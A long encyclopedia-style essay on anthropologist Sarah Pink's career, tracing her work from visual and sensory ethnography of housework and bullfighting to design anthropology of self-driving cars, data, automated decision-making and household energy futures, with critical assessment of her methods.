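# Sarah Pink: from visual and sensory ethnography to the design anthropology of emerging technologies

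## How did Sarah Pink come to visual and sensory ethnography?

Sarah Pink is a British-born anthropologist and documentary filmmaker at Monash University in Melbourne, Australia. She became known for her textbooks on doing research with cameras and with attention to the senses. She now studies how people live with automation, artificial intelligence (AI) and other technologies that are still in development or only just in use. Throughout her career she has studied everyday life, such as how people clean a bathroom, do the washing or walk through a town. Companies and public bodies work with her on automation because any forecast about self-driving cars or home automation includes a guess about what people will do with them, and an anthropologist of everyday life can check that guess. In *Ethnography at the edge of the future* (Pink and Burgos, 2017), a conversation with the media scholar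 Hugo Burgos, Pink said that a technology is only a possibility until people engage with it.

In ethnography, a researcher learns how people live by taking part in, watching and discussing their everyday activities. In the form social anthropologists developed in the early twentieth century, the researcher lives among a group of people for a year or more. Visual ethnographers also use photography and video, both to record participants and to learn with them. Sensory ethnographers attend to all the senses together, and to bodily knowledge that people seldom put into words. For example, someone may be able to tell from the feel of a kitchen floor under bare feet that it needs washing, but would probably not think to mention this in an interview about housework.

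### Kent, Manchester and the bullring

Pink took her first degree and her doctorate in anthropology at the University of Kent, and a master's in visual anthropology at the University of Manchester, according to Monash University's profile *Professor Sarah Pink*. She completed the master's in 1990 and the doctorate in 1996. She had already done a photographic project for a dissertation assignment as an undergraduate. The filmmaker David MacDougall influenced her early interest in reflexive documentary, in which filmmakers leave their own part in the encounter visible. In *Meet the Author*, an interview for the publisher Taylor & Francis, she calls the Manchester training "the single most important influence in my career". She explains that a camera connects her own position in the field with the experience of the participant and of the people who later watch the film, and that it lets participants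 demonstrate things they might struggle to describe.

Pink published her doctoral research on women and bullfighting in southern Spain as *Women and Bullfighting* in 1997. She had trained in film, but she found that television companies filmed the bullfights and very few fans did. Fans took photographs instead, so she mainly did the same.

Photographing bullfights taught Pink to anticipate the performance, which she had not gone there to learn. A photographer who waits to see the decisive movement misses it, so she had to learn the steps well enough to know what would happen next. Much of what she gained from the camera therefore came from learning to use it as the people around her did, apart from any value the pictures had as records. She later told the Academy of the Social Sciences in Australia, for its *Featured Fellow* series, that the project had also introduced her to public engagement.

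### Filming housework

Pink's next methods came out of three projects she did with the research arm of Unilever, which makes soaps, detergents and cleaning products. The two she considers most important dealt with how people clean and maintain their homes, and with laundry. Researchers can't usually live in a stranger's home for a year to study housework, so Pink developed two ways of learning a great deal in a visit.

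In a video tour, the participant leads the researcher through the home and explains the rooms and the things in them, while the researcher follows and films. Pink thinks of the video as the trace of a path that two people took together, an idea she draws from MacDougall and from the anthropologist Tim Ingold. Afterwards she watches it repeatedly. She argues that a recording is always played forward, despite the English phrase "playing back", because the viewer knows more each time and notices different things.

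In a video re-enactment, the participant performs a routine such as cleaning the bathroom or sorting the laundry for the camera, to show what they usually do and how they know how to do it. The researcher films, asks about details the participant would otherwise pass over, and tries to imagine what the task feels like. In one of Pink's studies, a participant scrubbed limescale off a bathroom, a job people seldom discuss with anyone. Pink and Morgan (2013), in *Short-Term Ethnography*, describe spending up to about four hours with one person in this way, and call it exhausting.

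*Home Truths* (2004), the book that grew out of the Unilever work, compares British and Spanish households. Participants decided whether to clean by how clothes, sinks and floors looked, smelled or felt. The sense they named varied between the two countries and between individuals. Pink thought people perceived their homes with all the senses at once, whichever one they mentioned, and talked about particular senses to express what they meant by clean and what sort of person they were.

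People often ask Pink whether participants behave differently on camera. She answers that she is not trying to observe what happens. Nobody does a task in exactly the same way twice, so even a researcher who watched every day for a year would not see what a person "usually" does. The participant knows that best, and in a re-enactment the participant and researcher produce an abstraction of it together. In the process, participants also discover things they did not realise they did.

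Pink's answer works better for some research questions than for others. A performance with commentary is strong evidence of how someone judges that a shirt needs washing. But a re-enactment only shows what the person believes their habits are, so a meter would be better for finding out how often they run the machine and at what temperature. Pink's answer also doesn't rule out that people scrub harder when a researcher visits.

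### The Loughborough years

Pink did much of this work at Loughborough University in the English Midlands. Her CV on the website of the research project How is Artificial Intelligence Changing Science? lists her as Professor of Social Sciences there from 2008 to 2012, but her profile at The Conversation, a news site for academic writers, gives her the same title from 2000. Most likely, she joined the university in 2000 and became a full professor in 2008, since the CV dates each post separately while the profile covers all her time at Loughborough in a single line. She moved to RMIT University in Melbourne in 2012 and kept a part-time professorship at Loughborough for a while afterwards.

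From about 2005 she studied Cittàslow, or Slow City, a movement of towns that try to protect local food, local character and an unhurried pace. Loughborough paid for the first stage and the Nuffield Foundation, a British charity, for the next. One Saturday in December 2006, residents of Mold, in north Wales, took her on a tour of the town. They walked, ate and talked while she photographed, filmed and recorded sound. It was a video tour of a whole town, and because the residents had designed it, they also chose what a visitor should understand by a Slow City. Pink (2008) uses the tour as the case study in an article on how people and researchers make places.

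Pink's 2007 article "Walking with Video" grew out of this research, particularly her walks around a community garden. She argues that a researcher who walks beside someone with a camera learns from the shared movement as well as from the talk, noticing details such as where the person slows down, what they step around and what they stop to touch. In *From visual methods to futures anthropologies*, she told her interviewers, Ibanez Bueno and Marín (2021), that the article was still among her favourites and one of her most cited. The method also proved easy to adapt. When she and her colleagues studied cyclists who were too fast to accompany, the cyclists wore small cameras and talked through the footage in later interviews. She later used the approach in cars.

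The last large part of the Loughborough work was about energy and digital technology at home. Pink and four colleagues, including Kerstin Leder Mackley, combined ethnography and design in *Making Homes* (2017). The researchers again used video tours and re-enactments. Across Pink's home studies, contact with a household ranged from a few hours to several visits.

The central question of the energy research became what people need to do to make their home "feel right". Householders used energy while doing this, but seldom had energy itself in mind. Pink noticed, for instance, how much digital media sat in the background on standby, neither properly on nor off, as part of the home. If she is right, advice about kilowatt-hours addresses something most people don't think about, and people will probably soon switch off a device that saves power but makes the house feel wrong. The finding concerns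 people's motives and doesn't measure how much electricity they use to make their homes comfortable.

### Two handbooks

When Pink published *Doing Visual Ethnography* in 2001, many social scientists did not take photography and video seriously as research methods. National research councils were reluctant to fund them and funded none of her first visual projects. In the book, she argues that images belong in the whole research process, from the first meeting with participants to publication. She also rejects the idea that a camera makes ethnography objective. By her definition, ethnographers create knowledge from their own experiences. They cannot offer the truth about a society, only a version as loyal as possible to the circumstances and relationships in which they learned it.

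The book went through further editions in 2007, 2013 and 2021. For the fourth, Pink wrote more about how digital and material things mix in photographic practice, and introduced a visual ethnography concerned with the future. She also discussed how images can help contest technological determinism, the assumption that technology by itself drives social change. Meanwhile, the tools had changed from CD-ROMs and DVDs to websites and then to the smartphone, which researchers now use to film, edit and share their work. By 2021 nearly all her projects included visual methods, and nobody questioned their validity any more.

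In *Doing Sensory Ethnography*, Pink (2009) extends the argument to the rest of the body. She starts from the claim that the senses are interconnected, and organises the book by research practice (preparing, taking part, interviewing, filming, analysing, presenting) instead of giving smell, touch and sound a chapter each. This partly corrects her own approach in *Home Truths*, which went sense by sense. She avoids the word "data" because she does not think ethnographers collect ready-made knowledge. She asks researchers to share activities with participants, notice what they learn through their own bodies, and explain openly how they turned it into academic findings.

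Three British sociologists, Paul Atkinson, Sara Delamont and William Housley, had complained in 2007 that ethnographers of this kind favour "rather vague ideas of experience" over systematic analysis. Pink replied that researchers can attend to experience without neglecting what people do and the things they do it with. Her housework studies support this, since they pay close attention to sinks and laundry. But she says plainly that readers will not learn how to do sensory ethnography from the book, so sceptics have few rules for checking the results. In the second edition, published in 2015, she reworked the chapters on methods, with one on the move "from observation to intervention" and another on research in a digital world.

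### The argument with David Howes

Pink's view of the senses put her at odds with David Howes of Concordia University in Montreal, one of the founders of the anthropology of the senses. In 1991 Howes had proposed that anthropologists compare cultures by how they rank the senses and what meaning they give them. For example, Howes and two colleagues discussed the Ongee of the Andaman Islands, who locate the identity and life force of every living being in its smell. Ingold objected in 2000 that this approach reduces the body to a carrier of meanings imposed by society. He wanted anthropologists to study how people perceive as they move and act.

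Pink largely took Ingold's side. In *The future of sensory anthropology/the anthropology of the senses*, published in the journal *Social Anthropology* in 2010, Pink argued that comparing sensory orders belonged to a style of anthropology that many had been rejecting by the 1990s. Pink thought a newer "sensory anthropology", informed by philosophy, geography and neurology, could absorb what was useful in the older approach.

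Howes, in the same issue, accused her of shadow boxing. He and his colleagues had worked with historians, geographers and artists from the start, and in 2004 he had named the interaction of the senses as the main theme of an anthology. Pink had cited nothing from the field later than 1991. His two more substantial objections were that calling neurology "essential" ranks scientists' ideas about perception above those of the people under study, and that an approach that begins with one person's sensations has little to offer on the communal side of perception or its politics. He also pointed out that the senses do not always agree. A stick in water, for example, looks different from how it feels.

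Pink answered that she had meant to describe the same shift as Howes, and that she had studied cultural categories of the senses herself in *Home Truths*. She added that if neurology is a cultural product, anthropology is one too.

Howes was right about the citations in that article, although Pink had discussed his later work in *Doing Sensory Ethnography* the year before. Her best evidence also came from comparing two countries, so it is odd to treat comparison as something anthropology had outgrown. They seem to disagree about where to begin. Howes starts with a culture's model of the senses and uses it to interpret people's habits, whereas Pink starts with a person doing a household task and asks which categories that person uses. Her approach is better at detecting differences between neighbours. But she largely did not address his point about politics, which also applies to the energy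 research, because members of a household may disagree about what "feels right" or have unequal power to settle it.

Ingold joined the debate in 2011, and he and Howes went on arguing long after Pink had moved on to other topics. Ingold (2022) published a *Response to David Howes*, and *The misperception of the environment* (Howes, 2022), published in a different journal, criticised Ingold for treating the senses too abstractly. The dispute did not stop Howes from citing Pink's work. In a 2013 survey on the website Sensory Studies, he listed *Home Truths* among examples of anthropologists using their own senses as a means of analysis.

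### Short visits or long fieldwork

Her other long-running dispute is about how much time ethnographers should spend with the people they study. In 2004, Delamont defined "proper ethnography" as participant observation, done by living with those people. Pink replied in *Doing Sensory Ethnography* that this is often impractical in a modern Western home or in a workplace that grants limited access. She insisted that her own methods are not shortcuts to the same material.

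Pink and Jennifer Morgan made a fuller case for short fieldwork in 2013, using a study of safety at work in a British health care trust where Morgan spent six weeks. Morgan was frustrated that she could hardly see any safety knowledge, since there were few signs or notices to follow up. She wrote to Pink in Melbourne, who suggested watching for moments when staff took care of themselves without calling it safety. Morgan then noticed the hand gel, the uniforms and the mobile phones that made workers feel safe, and a nurse's habit of removing a fingertip from a glove to feel for a vein when taking blood. The researchers named this "quiet safety". They argue that short fieldwork compensates for its length by being more intense, through close encounters, almost daily discussion of theory, and repeated viewing of the recordings. Some of their questions were too intrusive for any participant to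 tolerate for a year.

Defenders of long fieldwork have not generally criticised Pink by name, but their arguments are relevant to her methods. Signe Howell, in the Open Encyclopedia of Anthropology, argues that what people say they do often differs greatly from what they do, and that only long fieldwork reveals this. Alpa Shah (2017), in *Ethnography?*, stresses the role of surprise. She had planned a doctorate on a UNICEF programme in India, but discovered that the programme existed only on paper, and ended up following migrant labourers to brick factories and chasing wild elephants at night with villagers.

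Daniel Miller, an anthropologist at University College London, told EPIC, a conference for ethnographers in industry, that companies that ask for a quick ethnography are asking for a short marathon. He had been studying hospice patients near London alongside a much longer study of village life. Villagers repeatedly told him that their neighbours would help anyone who asked, but when he asked whether they had ever asked for help themselves, they said they never had. He found many of them isolated and lonely, although everybody called the place friendly.

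Pink answers Howell's objection best. In a re-enactment the participant has to do the task, so the researcher can watch as well as listen, even if the performance is not an ordinary day. Shah's objection is harder for her to answer. Morgan's question changed within days, but it was still about safety at work, which the funder was paying to study, just as Unilever was interested in cleaning and laundry. A researcher who arrives for an afternoon with a topic already agreed is unlikely to find out that it was the wrong one. Miller's villagers fall somewhere in between, because a visitor could have asked them the same question in an hour but might not have known to ask it.

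Pink and Morgan do not claim that short fieldwork is a better replacement for long fieldwork, and Pink told Burgos that perhaps what she does "is not strictly anthropology". But she did have the traditional training, including about a year of doctoral fieldwork, before she turned to studying kitchens and bathrooms. Howell, who studied a people in the Malaysian rainforest before she studied adoption in Norway, thinks that is the right order for anyone who plans to work close to home.

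## How did Melbourne and Sweden turn her work towards design, automation and the future?

Pink joined RMIT in 2012 as a professor of design and media ethnography. She directed its Digital Ethnography Research Centre from 2015 to 2017 and was a Distinguished Professor from 2016 to 2018. At Loughborough she had mostly studied what people did with things they already owned. In Melbourne she worked alongside designers and researchers of phones, games and social media. From 2015 she also worked with a group in Sweden on self-driving cars, which were not yet on sale.

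### Online and offline life

Larissa Hjorth, an artist who studies mobile games, and Heather Horst, who studies how people use mobile phones, had founded the Digital Ethnography Research Centre in December 2012. Pink joined soon afterwards. The centre's members studied digital media in everyday life, especially in Asia and the Pacific, and ran workshops on research methods. According to its *About Us* page, one of its three groups worked on combining ethnography with design. Some projects had company partners. Pink, Hjorth and Horst, for instance, worked with the chip maker Intel to study how older and younger people in Tokyo, Melbourne and Shanghai used their phones' location features.

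Pink and five RMIT colleagues set out their shared approach in the textbook *Digital Ethnography* (Pink, Horst and colleagues, 2016). They argue that researchers should not treat online and offline life as separate worlds, and call this approach "non-digital-centric". For example, to understand phone calls within Jamaican families spread over several countries, Horst had to know what those families expect of grandmothers, men and children. Co-author Tania Lewis studied "permablitzes" in Melbourne, which have a website but are mainly gatherings where people turn someone's lawn into vegetable beds.

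The principle also applies to methods. Someone studying digital media may learn more by working without digital tools, or by asking about something else. In the Loughborough energy research, for example, Pink's team asked about household routines.

*Digital Materialities*, a collection that Pink, Ardèvol and Lanzeni edited in the same year, makes the argument more theoretically. It describes the digital and the material as "entangled elements of the same processes, activities and intentionalities". Pink (2019) gives a later example in *Digital Social Futures Research*. Tesla can change a car through a software update after selling it, so the physical car is never quite finished, and part of owning it is waiting for what it will do next.

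Researchers who treat online and offline life as one world still have to decide how to behave in each. Győr (2017), in a review of *Digital Ethnography*, thought the book somewhat neglected ethics, such as what researchers owe the members of an online group they join without saying who they are. People on a forum may not know that an anthropologist is present, because they can't see the researcher as they could in person.

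### Broken data

In 2016 Pink and her colleagues started the Data Ethnographies Lab at RMIT. They were worried about predictive analytics, the use of large sets of past records to forecast what people will do. The group published its position papers directly online because Pink expected a journal to take two years, which she thought would be too late. For one workshop, they borrowed an idea from researchers who study how technology breaks and who mends it, rather than how people invent it. They asked what would happen if they looked at data the same way.

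Pink and the Swedish ethnographer Vaike Fors studied 18 people in Australia and Sweden who tracked their own activity. *Broken data* (2018), by Pink, Ruckenstein and colleagues, describes how one of them, David, showed Pink an activity tracker that he was still wearing although it had stopped working about three days earlier. It had never counted his cycling, so he had started putting it in his jeans pocket, where pedalling registered as a few steps. He had stopped logging his swims because they didn't add to his step count. When Pink asked how useful all this was to the company, he said he felt no responsibility to give it accurate data. His records made sense to him, but would mislead anyone who took the step counts literally.

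Minna Ruckenstein's example in the same article involves much more data. She and her colleagues were preparing tens of millions of messages from a Finnish discussion site, covering 15 years, for research. They found a gap in 2004 and 2005 that nobody at the company could explain. They also found a surge in July 2009 that came from a spam bot, though they had first suspected that some dramatic event had set people talking.

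Pink and her colleagues conclude that people should be wary of predictions from such data. They show convincingly that an analyst who has only the numbers can miss serious errors. But a forecast based on flawed records can still be useful, especially if the flaws are small or stay the same over time. The article does not test this by comparing forecasts with what people then did, and 18 self-trackers are too few to show how common David's habits are. The warning matters most when an organisation uses the record to judge one person. In *Broken Data*, a short account for sociologists, Pink (2019) mentions insurers and the police. An insurer who read David's step count would misjudge him even if the average across many people were accurate.

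### Getting lost on purpose

Meanwhile Pink was learning to work with designers. Design anthropologists study how people live and try to shape what designers make for them. Her main partner in this at RMIT was Yoko Akama, a designer who led the centre's design and ethnography group. After a symposium at the end of 2014, they ran a series of workshops on uncertainty, and in 2018 they published *Uncertainty and Possibility* with Shanti Sumartojo.

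In an interview with Bautista Santiago and Contreras Román (2023), *Sentir el futuro, descentrar la antropología* ("Feeling the future, decentring anthropology"), Pink described the workshops. In England, Akama took a group to explore a more or less abandoned building. In other workshops, people had to build unfamiliar objects from materials they did not know, without instructions. Akama and Pink wanted participants to feel lost. People who don't know what a material is for have to try things out, and may think of something they would not otherwise have considered. Organisations, however, usually treat uncertainty as a risk to identify and reduce.

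The partners themselves had to put up with some uncertainty. In Pink and Burgos, Pink said that she and Akama each had to give up some of their own discipline's habits, and that anthropologists are too good at defending theirs.

Pink accepts that uncertainty can also be destructive, but we learn less about this from the workshops. People who spend an afternoon in an empty building have chosen to be there and can go home, while someone who does not know whether they will have a job next month may be less willing to experiment.

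### An anthropology of futures

In 2014 Pink and Juan Francisco Salazar, an anthropologist and documentary filmmaker, formed the Future Anthropologies Network within the European Association of Social Anthropologists (EASA). It came out of a workshop at EASA's conference in Tallinn, where twenty to thirty people worked on a ten-point manifesto.

The text on the page of EASA's *Future Anthropologies Network* commits members to intervening in disputes about the future as well as studying them, and to taking responsibility for what they do. They will work across disciplines and countries, make compromises, build on older anthropology and make themselves understood by others. They see futures as plural and uncertain, and want to look beyond humans to the environments and technologies they live with. The tone is unruly, and the ninth point allows members to be "epistemologically filthy, improvisational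 and undisciplined".

Pink's case for this is partly practical. She told Response-ability.tech, the website of a technology conference, that economists, policymakers and technology designers already talk about the future as if they could predict it. Anthropologists who write only about the past and present can criticise those predictions but will have little influence on the people who make them.

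She also thinks a change in how anthropologists write has made it harder for them to study the future. In the 1980s they became uneasy about describing people in a timeless present, as if they never changed, and began to write about them in the past tense. Pink considers this an important ethical advance, but one that limited the discipline to what had already happened. In her view, asking people about their hopes does not solve the problem, because what someone imagines in 2022 is evidence about 2022. She wants researchers and participants to create experiences that do not yet exist and find out how these feel, so that they can learn which values people might act on without claiming to know what they will do.

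Her objection also applies to some extent to her own method, since people who try out an imitation of the future are still people of today. But they are at least responding to something that happens to them, rather than answering a question about it.

Pink and Salazar set out the programme in *Anthropologies and Futures* (2017), which they edited with Andrew Irving and Johannes Sjöberg. The chapters range from rewilding in Europe to migrants arriving in Italy. Reviewing the book, Berglund (2018) liked much in individual chapters, but complained that Pink and Salazar gave few illustrations of what they meant and little history of earlier work on the future. She also noticed that much of the book rested on principles anthropologists had followed for decades, such as listening respectfully. This is a fair criticism of a group whose manifesto promises to build on tradition. The illustrations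 Berglund wanted were easier to find in Sweden, where Pink was by then working with a car company.

### Fifteen commuters and five families

In 2015, designers at Volvo Cars in Gothenburg approached researchers at Halmstad University, on the Swedish west coast, because they wanted to understand what people expected of self-driving cars and how they would experience them. Fors, Smith and colleagues (2026) describe the partnership in *Disrupting Intelligent Mobilities Systems*. Pink was part of the team with Fors, Thomas Lindgren and Katalin Osz, and her CV at How is Artificial Intelligence Changing Science? lists a visiting professorship at Halmstad in 2016 and 2017. Vinnova, the Swedish innovation agency, funded the main project from 2016 to 2018.

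*Human Expectations and Experiences of Autonomous Driving* (Rydström, Pink and colleagues, 2018) reports that the team began with 15 commuters. The researchers visited them at home, filmed them getting ready for work using Pink's video re-enactment method, and then rode with them into the city while Pink filmed a video tour in the moving car. The commuters used their smartphones to add to what the car could do, and most said they would give up the car and keep the phone if they had to choose. *The contingent futures of the mobile present* (Pink, Fors and Glöss, 2018) used this pairing of car and phone to apply Pink's idea of technology as possibility to automation.

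Lindgren and his colleagues also followed five families for 18 months as they lived with partly automated cars. Some of the cars steered and kept their speed while the driver watched the road. Others could drive themselves under certain conditions but might prompt the driver to take over. People were hopeful and curious, but also embarrassed when the car did something other drivers would find odd. Some tried to "feel with" the car to work out what it was doing. For another study, the team read a Swedish forum for Tesla enthusiasts for ten months and traced three active owners back more than two years, to before they bought their cars.

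None of these people had been in a fully self-driving car. Volvo therefore adapted some of its XC90s for Wizard of Oz tests, in which a hidden person operates a machine that seems to run itself. In one test-track study, participants tried different ways of handing over control, including paddles on the steering wheel, a menu and the gear shifter. In another, the team studied whether participants trusted the car and could comfortably do other things in it. Pink describes such research as about "futures that haven't really happened, won't really happen, but that could happen".

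The samples were small, and the participants were not typical. Volvo can't estimate from fifteen commuters what share of drivers would rather lose the car than the phone, and people might not give up what they say they would. Members of a Tesla fan forum like new cars, and families who agree to test Volvo's probably do too. But a researcher in the passenger seat can notice a connection, such as the one between car and phone, that a questionnaire about self-driving might leave out. Eighteen months is also long enough for a family's expectations to change, so the complaint about short visits applies less here than to the housework studies. The use of a hidden driver is harder to assess, because participants experienced a car that drives about as well as a person, and a computer makes different mistakes.

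### Crumbs on the back seat

In 2018 Volvo presented the 360c, a fully self-driving concept car. Volvo's pictures showed people reading, sleeping or socialising in immaculate interiors that could be arranged for work or rest. Other companies' pictures were similar, often showing smartly dressed people holding a meeting.

The cars that Pink, Fors and Lindgren had been filming were full of belongings. Pink told Ibanez Bueno and Marín about children's toys and crumbs all over the back seats, and asked why the car of the future should be any cleaner. Automation removes the work of driving, but children will still eat and play in the car. The mess also shows how a family uses the car, because people leave things where they expect to need them again. Someone would have to clear these things away before the car could change from an office into a bedroom.

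Even if nobody takes these advertisements literally, a company's picture of the future can influence what its own staff feel able to say. One of Volvo's interaction designers suggested as much when telling the researchers that in big meetings it was safest to "stick to the company's narrative so it won't be wrong". However, the argument depends on who owns the car. It works well for a family car, but less well for a taxi or a shared car, where passengers take their toys with them and the operator can pay a cleaner.

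### Getting designers and cities to listen

The researchers found it hard to bring such findings into the company. At their first big workshop, they offered Volvo's staff detailed accounts of everyday life, but the staff needed firm requirements for a car. The same interaction designer later called it a "shock", and said research papers sent him to sleep within five minutes. He would have preferred informal conversations around a kitchen table.

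The team then turned its findings into a card game about self-driving, an exhibition for Volvo's internal conferences, and a comic strip of one journey, drawn by Osz. From 2018 the team used some of these materials in workshops that brought Volvo together with planners from Gothenburg and Helsingborg and public transport strategists. The cities wanted lower emissions and fewer private cars, whereas Volvo had made private cars for about a century. City staff also felt outnumbered and found the academic style of the workshops difficult.

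The researchers decided to get the organisations talking to each other before inviting residents. In the workshops, planners and car designers compared maps of commuters' routines to find common interests, and acted out everyday situations to develop ideas for shared transport. In one session they drew up principles for future mobility based on fieldwork in local communities. This order was probably sensible, given how much the partners differed. But it meant that residents at first took part mainly through the researchers' materials, and could not object if a card or map misrepresented them.

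### Films for people in a hurry

Film was the format Pink knew best. She and Nadia Astari directed *Laundry Lives*, a documentary continuing her long interest in washing. A full-length film suits a festival, but a busy engineer may never watch it, so they also put six short clips from it on a website. Pink calls these "incisive clips", each making one point meant to surprise viewers or challenge an assumption. She and her colleagues had made more than 30 such clips from the Loughborough energy research and shown them at seminars and to companies. They also made clips about driving.

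Pink prefers video clips to virtual reality because anyone can watch them on a phone. The clips also let a company's staff see a participant at home or in the car without reading a paper about it. Pink (2024) still uses them, along with design cards and reports styled like a consultancy's but with a different message about technology.

A clip can raise doubts about an assumption more easily than it can resolve them. The researchers choose whom to show, and a viewer who has watched one person sort the washing can't tell whether the next household does it the same way. Seeing one dirty back seat may be enough to start a useful conversation with a designer who has only pictured clean cars, but deciding how many cars need a washable floor would take a survey.

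## What does she direct and research at Monash University?

Pink moved to Monash in 2018 and founded the Emerging Technologies Research Lab, which she still directs. She holds a joint post in the Faculty of Information Technology and the Faculty of Art, Design and Architecture, and the lab belongs to both. She told the Academy of the Social Sciences in Australia that the lab grew from six members to well over thirty in seven years. Its members study home energy, aged care, electronic waste, drones and robots in public places, among other things.

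In Snell's interview with her, *The Future is Mundane*, Pink said she founded the lab to complicate the usual story that technologies will shape society. Its members ask how people will help shape the technologies. Researchers with this purpose will be good at finding people who do something unexpected with a device, so the lab is not a neutral test of the story. They still have to show that enough people do it to matter, for example to an electricity network.

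### The national centre on automated decisions

Pink also works in the ARC Centre of Excellence for Automated Decision-Making and Society (ADM+S). Automated decision-making is the use of software, including AI, to make or support decisions that people used to make, such as how much to charge someone for insurance. The Australian Research Council (ARC), a government body for university research funding, funds the centre. The centre opened in 2020 and has funding until 2027, according to UNSW's *ARC Automated Decision Making + Society*. Its researchers work at eight Australian universities. They belong to four programmes, on data, machines, institutions and people, and collaborate across programmes in four focus areas: news and media, mobilities, health and social services.

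Pink is one of the centre's chief investigators, the senior researchers who share responsibility for planning and carrying out its work. In July 2023 she also co-led the people programme and the transport and mobilities area, as Dela Cruz (2023) reported in *Prof Sarah Pink awarded 2023 Australian Laureate Fellowship*. The centre's profile of her, still online in July 2026, lists her as a chief investigator but does not mention the other two posts, so it is unclear whether she still holds them. The centre has since widened the transport area to include energy and migration, and now calls it Mobilities.

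Her co-leader in transport was Flora Salim, a computer scientist at UNSW Sydney. In the ADM+S Centre's podcast *Automated Decision-Making in Transport and Mobilities* (2022), the two explained how their work fits together. Salim uses data from roads and vehicles to predict how people will travel and how a network can recover from a flood. Pink's group looks for reasons the data may not contain, such as a sick child who can't go to day care. Her colleague Jeni Lee made films with two blind participants and one deaf participant about the problems self-driving and electric cars might create for them.

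Pink and Emma Quilty also studied what Australian companies, government bodies and consultancies expected from automated transport. The benefits promised in the reports Quilty analysed were safety, lower emissions and comfort, the same ones Pink had heard about when she began working on self-driving cars in Sweden. She and her Swedish colleagues had expected to study such cars on the road around Gothenburg in 2020, but the cars weren't there. She concluded that self-driving cars might never arrive in the form people first imagined. Companies have since expanded driverless taxi services in American and Chinese cities. Pink could fairly reply that these taxis are not self-driving family cars, but her prediction is so vague that almost no outcome could disprove it.

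### Three books from 2022

In *Emerging Technologies / Life at the Edge of the Future*, Pink combines two of her earlier arguments. She argues that people decide much of what a technology becomes by improvising with it, so anthropologists should help plan it before it arrives. *Design Ethnography*, which she wrote with Fors, Sumartojo, Strengers and two other colleagues, is about how to do this. They argue that ethnographers who work with designers should help decide what to make, as well as supply facts about users.

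Pink edited *Everyday Automation* with Martin Berg, Deborah Lupton and Minna Ruckenstein. The editors want to "rehumanise" automation, as Nickels (2022) explains in *New book*. They argue that AI and automated decision-making develop over time and need "ongoing stabilisation, repair and care" from the people who live and work with them. For example, Ruckenstein's team had to notice a spam bot in its Finnish messages before anyone could sensibly use the data. The book came out six months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the contributors could not consider AI systems that find and fix some of their own errors. People still maintain those systems, but how much work this takes and who does it may have changed a good deal.

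### How households might use electricity in 2030 and 2050

The lab's project Digital Energy Futures ran from 2019 to early 2023. Yolande Strengers, a sociologist who studies smart technology and energy demand, led the project, and Pink was one of her main colleagues. The ARC funded it in partnership with Energy Consumers Australia, which represents electricity customers, and two companies that run local electricity networks, Ausgrid in New South Wales and AusNet Services in Victoria. Network companies have to decide years ahead how much capacity to build. The researchers asked how Australians' daily lives might change and how this would affect electricity demand, especially at peak times.

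The researchers began with the industry's expectations. Strengers said in Monash University's *Energy transition at risk unless future needs of consumers are better understood* that they found no data about everyday life in 46 scenarios from 14 industry reports. They then recruited 72 households through a survey of the two companies' customers. Because of COVID-19, they did the ethnography online, and participants showed them what they used at home, including one woman's battery-powered tools.

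The team identified 45 trends from this fieldwork. Monash University's *The future home* reports that people were doing more at home and expected to continue. They used more devices at the same time in different rooms, which could mean heating or cooling more of the house. Bushfire smoke, pollen and the coronavirus were making them interested in air purifiers, and they expected to receive more health care at home as they aged. A forecast that assumed people would live as they do now, with more efficient appliances, would miss most of these changes.

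Lockdowns are a reason for caution, since many participants had little choice about staying at home. Strengers argued that the pandemic had accelerated the trends and that many householders expected them to last.

Monash University's *Methodology* sets out how the researchers planned to connect the fieldwork to numerical forecasts. After the ethnographers had identified trends, Energy Consumers Australia would add questions to its regular survey to test the main findings on a representative sample. Ausgrid and AusNet would then work with the researchers to build the results into their forecasting methods. For example, if the ethnographers noticed people running air purifiers all night, the survey could measure what share of households did so, and a forecaster could multiply the number of such households by the power each purifier uses.

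The team also held ten workshops, in which 42 people explored topics such as where neighbours might charge electric cars in 2027 and how daily routines might change in the extreme weather of 2050. Pink was lead author of the resulting report, *Foresights for Future Living*, as ECD Online noted in *How will Aust households use energy in the future?*

The project's last report, *Digital Energy Futures* (Strengers, Kaviani and colleagues, 2023), presents four scenarios based on the project's evidence, two for 2030 and two for 2050. Strengers and three others were its lead authors, and Pink helped develop the method and write the text. In one 2030 scenario, people fill their homes with devices for comfort and entertainment, and their automation takes no account of the grid. In the other, they share renewable energy with their neighbours. In one 2050 scenario, schools and workplaces change their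 hours to avoid the heat, and some people take a siesta. In the other, homes are highly automated, but people override the automation during extreme weather, when the grid may need it most.

Three invented households live through these futures. Xinyi, for instance, is a nursing assistant whose landlord won't install solar panels. By 2050 she has lost her job to robots and has to choose between a comfortable temperature and paying her bills. Her story illustrates how two homes with the same climate and electricity price can have very different options, a difference that averages hide.

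The industry scenarios assume that more automation will make demand more predictable. Strengers and her colleagues argue that giving householders more say would do this better, because they override automated systems to stay in control. Their evidence supports the claim about overrides, but it doesn't show that a grid that depends on willing households would be more predictable than an automated one with some overrides. That depends on how many people override the system at once, and 72 households are too few to estimate that number.

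The last report gave forecasters scenarios to model and data to start from. When it came out in February 2023, Ausgrid and AusNet were still considering whether to use the findings in their planning.

In a later study for three other Victorian network companies, Pink, Strengers and colleagues combined ethnography in 36 households with 1,325 survey responses and described nine possible future peaks in demand, according to Monash University's *Future Home Demand report released*. In April and May 2025, more than 5,000 Australians answered a national survey that built on the trends from both projects, according to Monash University's *Household and home business research*. Pink co-leads one part of the project behind the survey, Scenarios for Future Living.

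Monash University's *Climate risks deepen energy hardships* reports that most households with an electric car in the 2025 survey would prefer to control their appliances themselves during extreme weather. Pink described something similar in the 2022 podcast: most people in the earlier research wanted to charge their car in their own garage, so that they could decide when to switch the charger on and know the car was there if they needed it. The survey is the best evidence so far that the wish for control is common beyond the homes the ethnographers studied. But people may act differently in a heatwave from how they answered in autumn, which the network companies could check against their own records.

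### Older people and smart homes

Home technology may matter most to people who need care. According to Monash University's *Emerging technologies disconnected from our future climate-constrained energy realities*, a 2026 Scenarios for Future Living report that Pink did not co-write warns that power cuts put home-based health care and remote monitoring at risk.

Pink had already worked with older people on a smart-home trial by McLean Care, an aged-care provider in northern New South Wales that won a A$1.15 million grant to test the technology with older Australians. Researchers from the lab studied how the participants got on with it. Pink directed a documentary, *Smart Homes for Seniors* (2021), about the everyday lives of older people in rural Australia and their possible futures with such technology. She treats this kind of filmmaking as a research method in its own right, and also used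 it with middle-class Indonesian families in *Laundry Lives*. The participants help make the film, and their accounts can contradict what companies say an automated home will be like.

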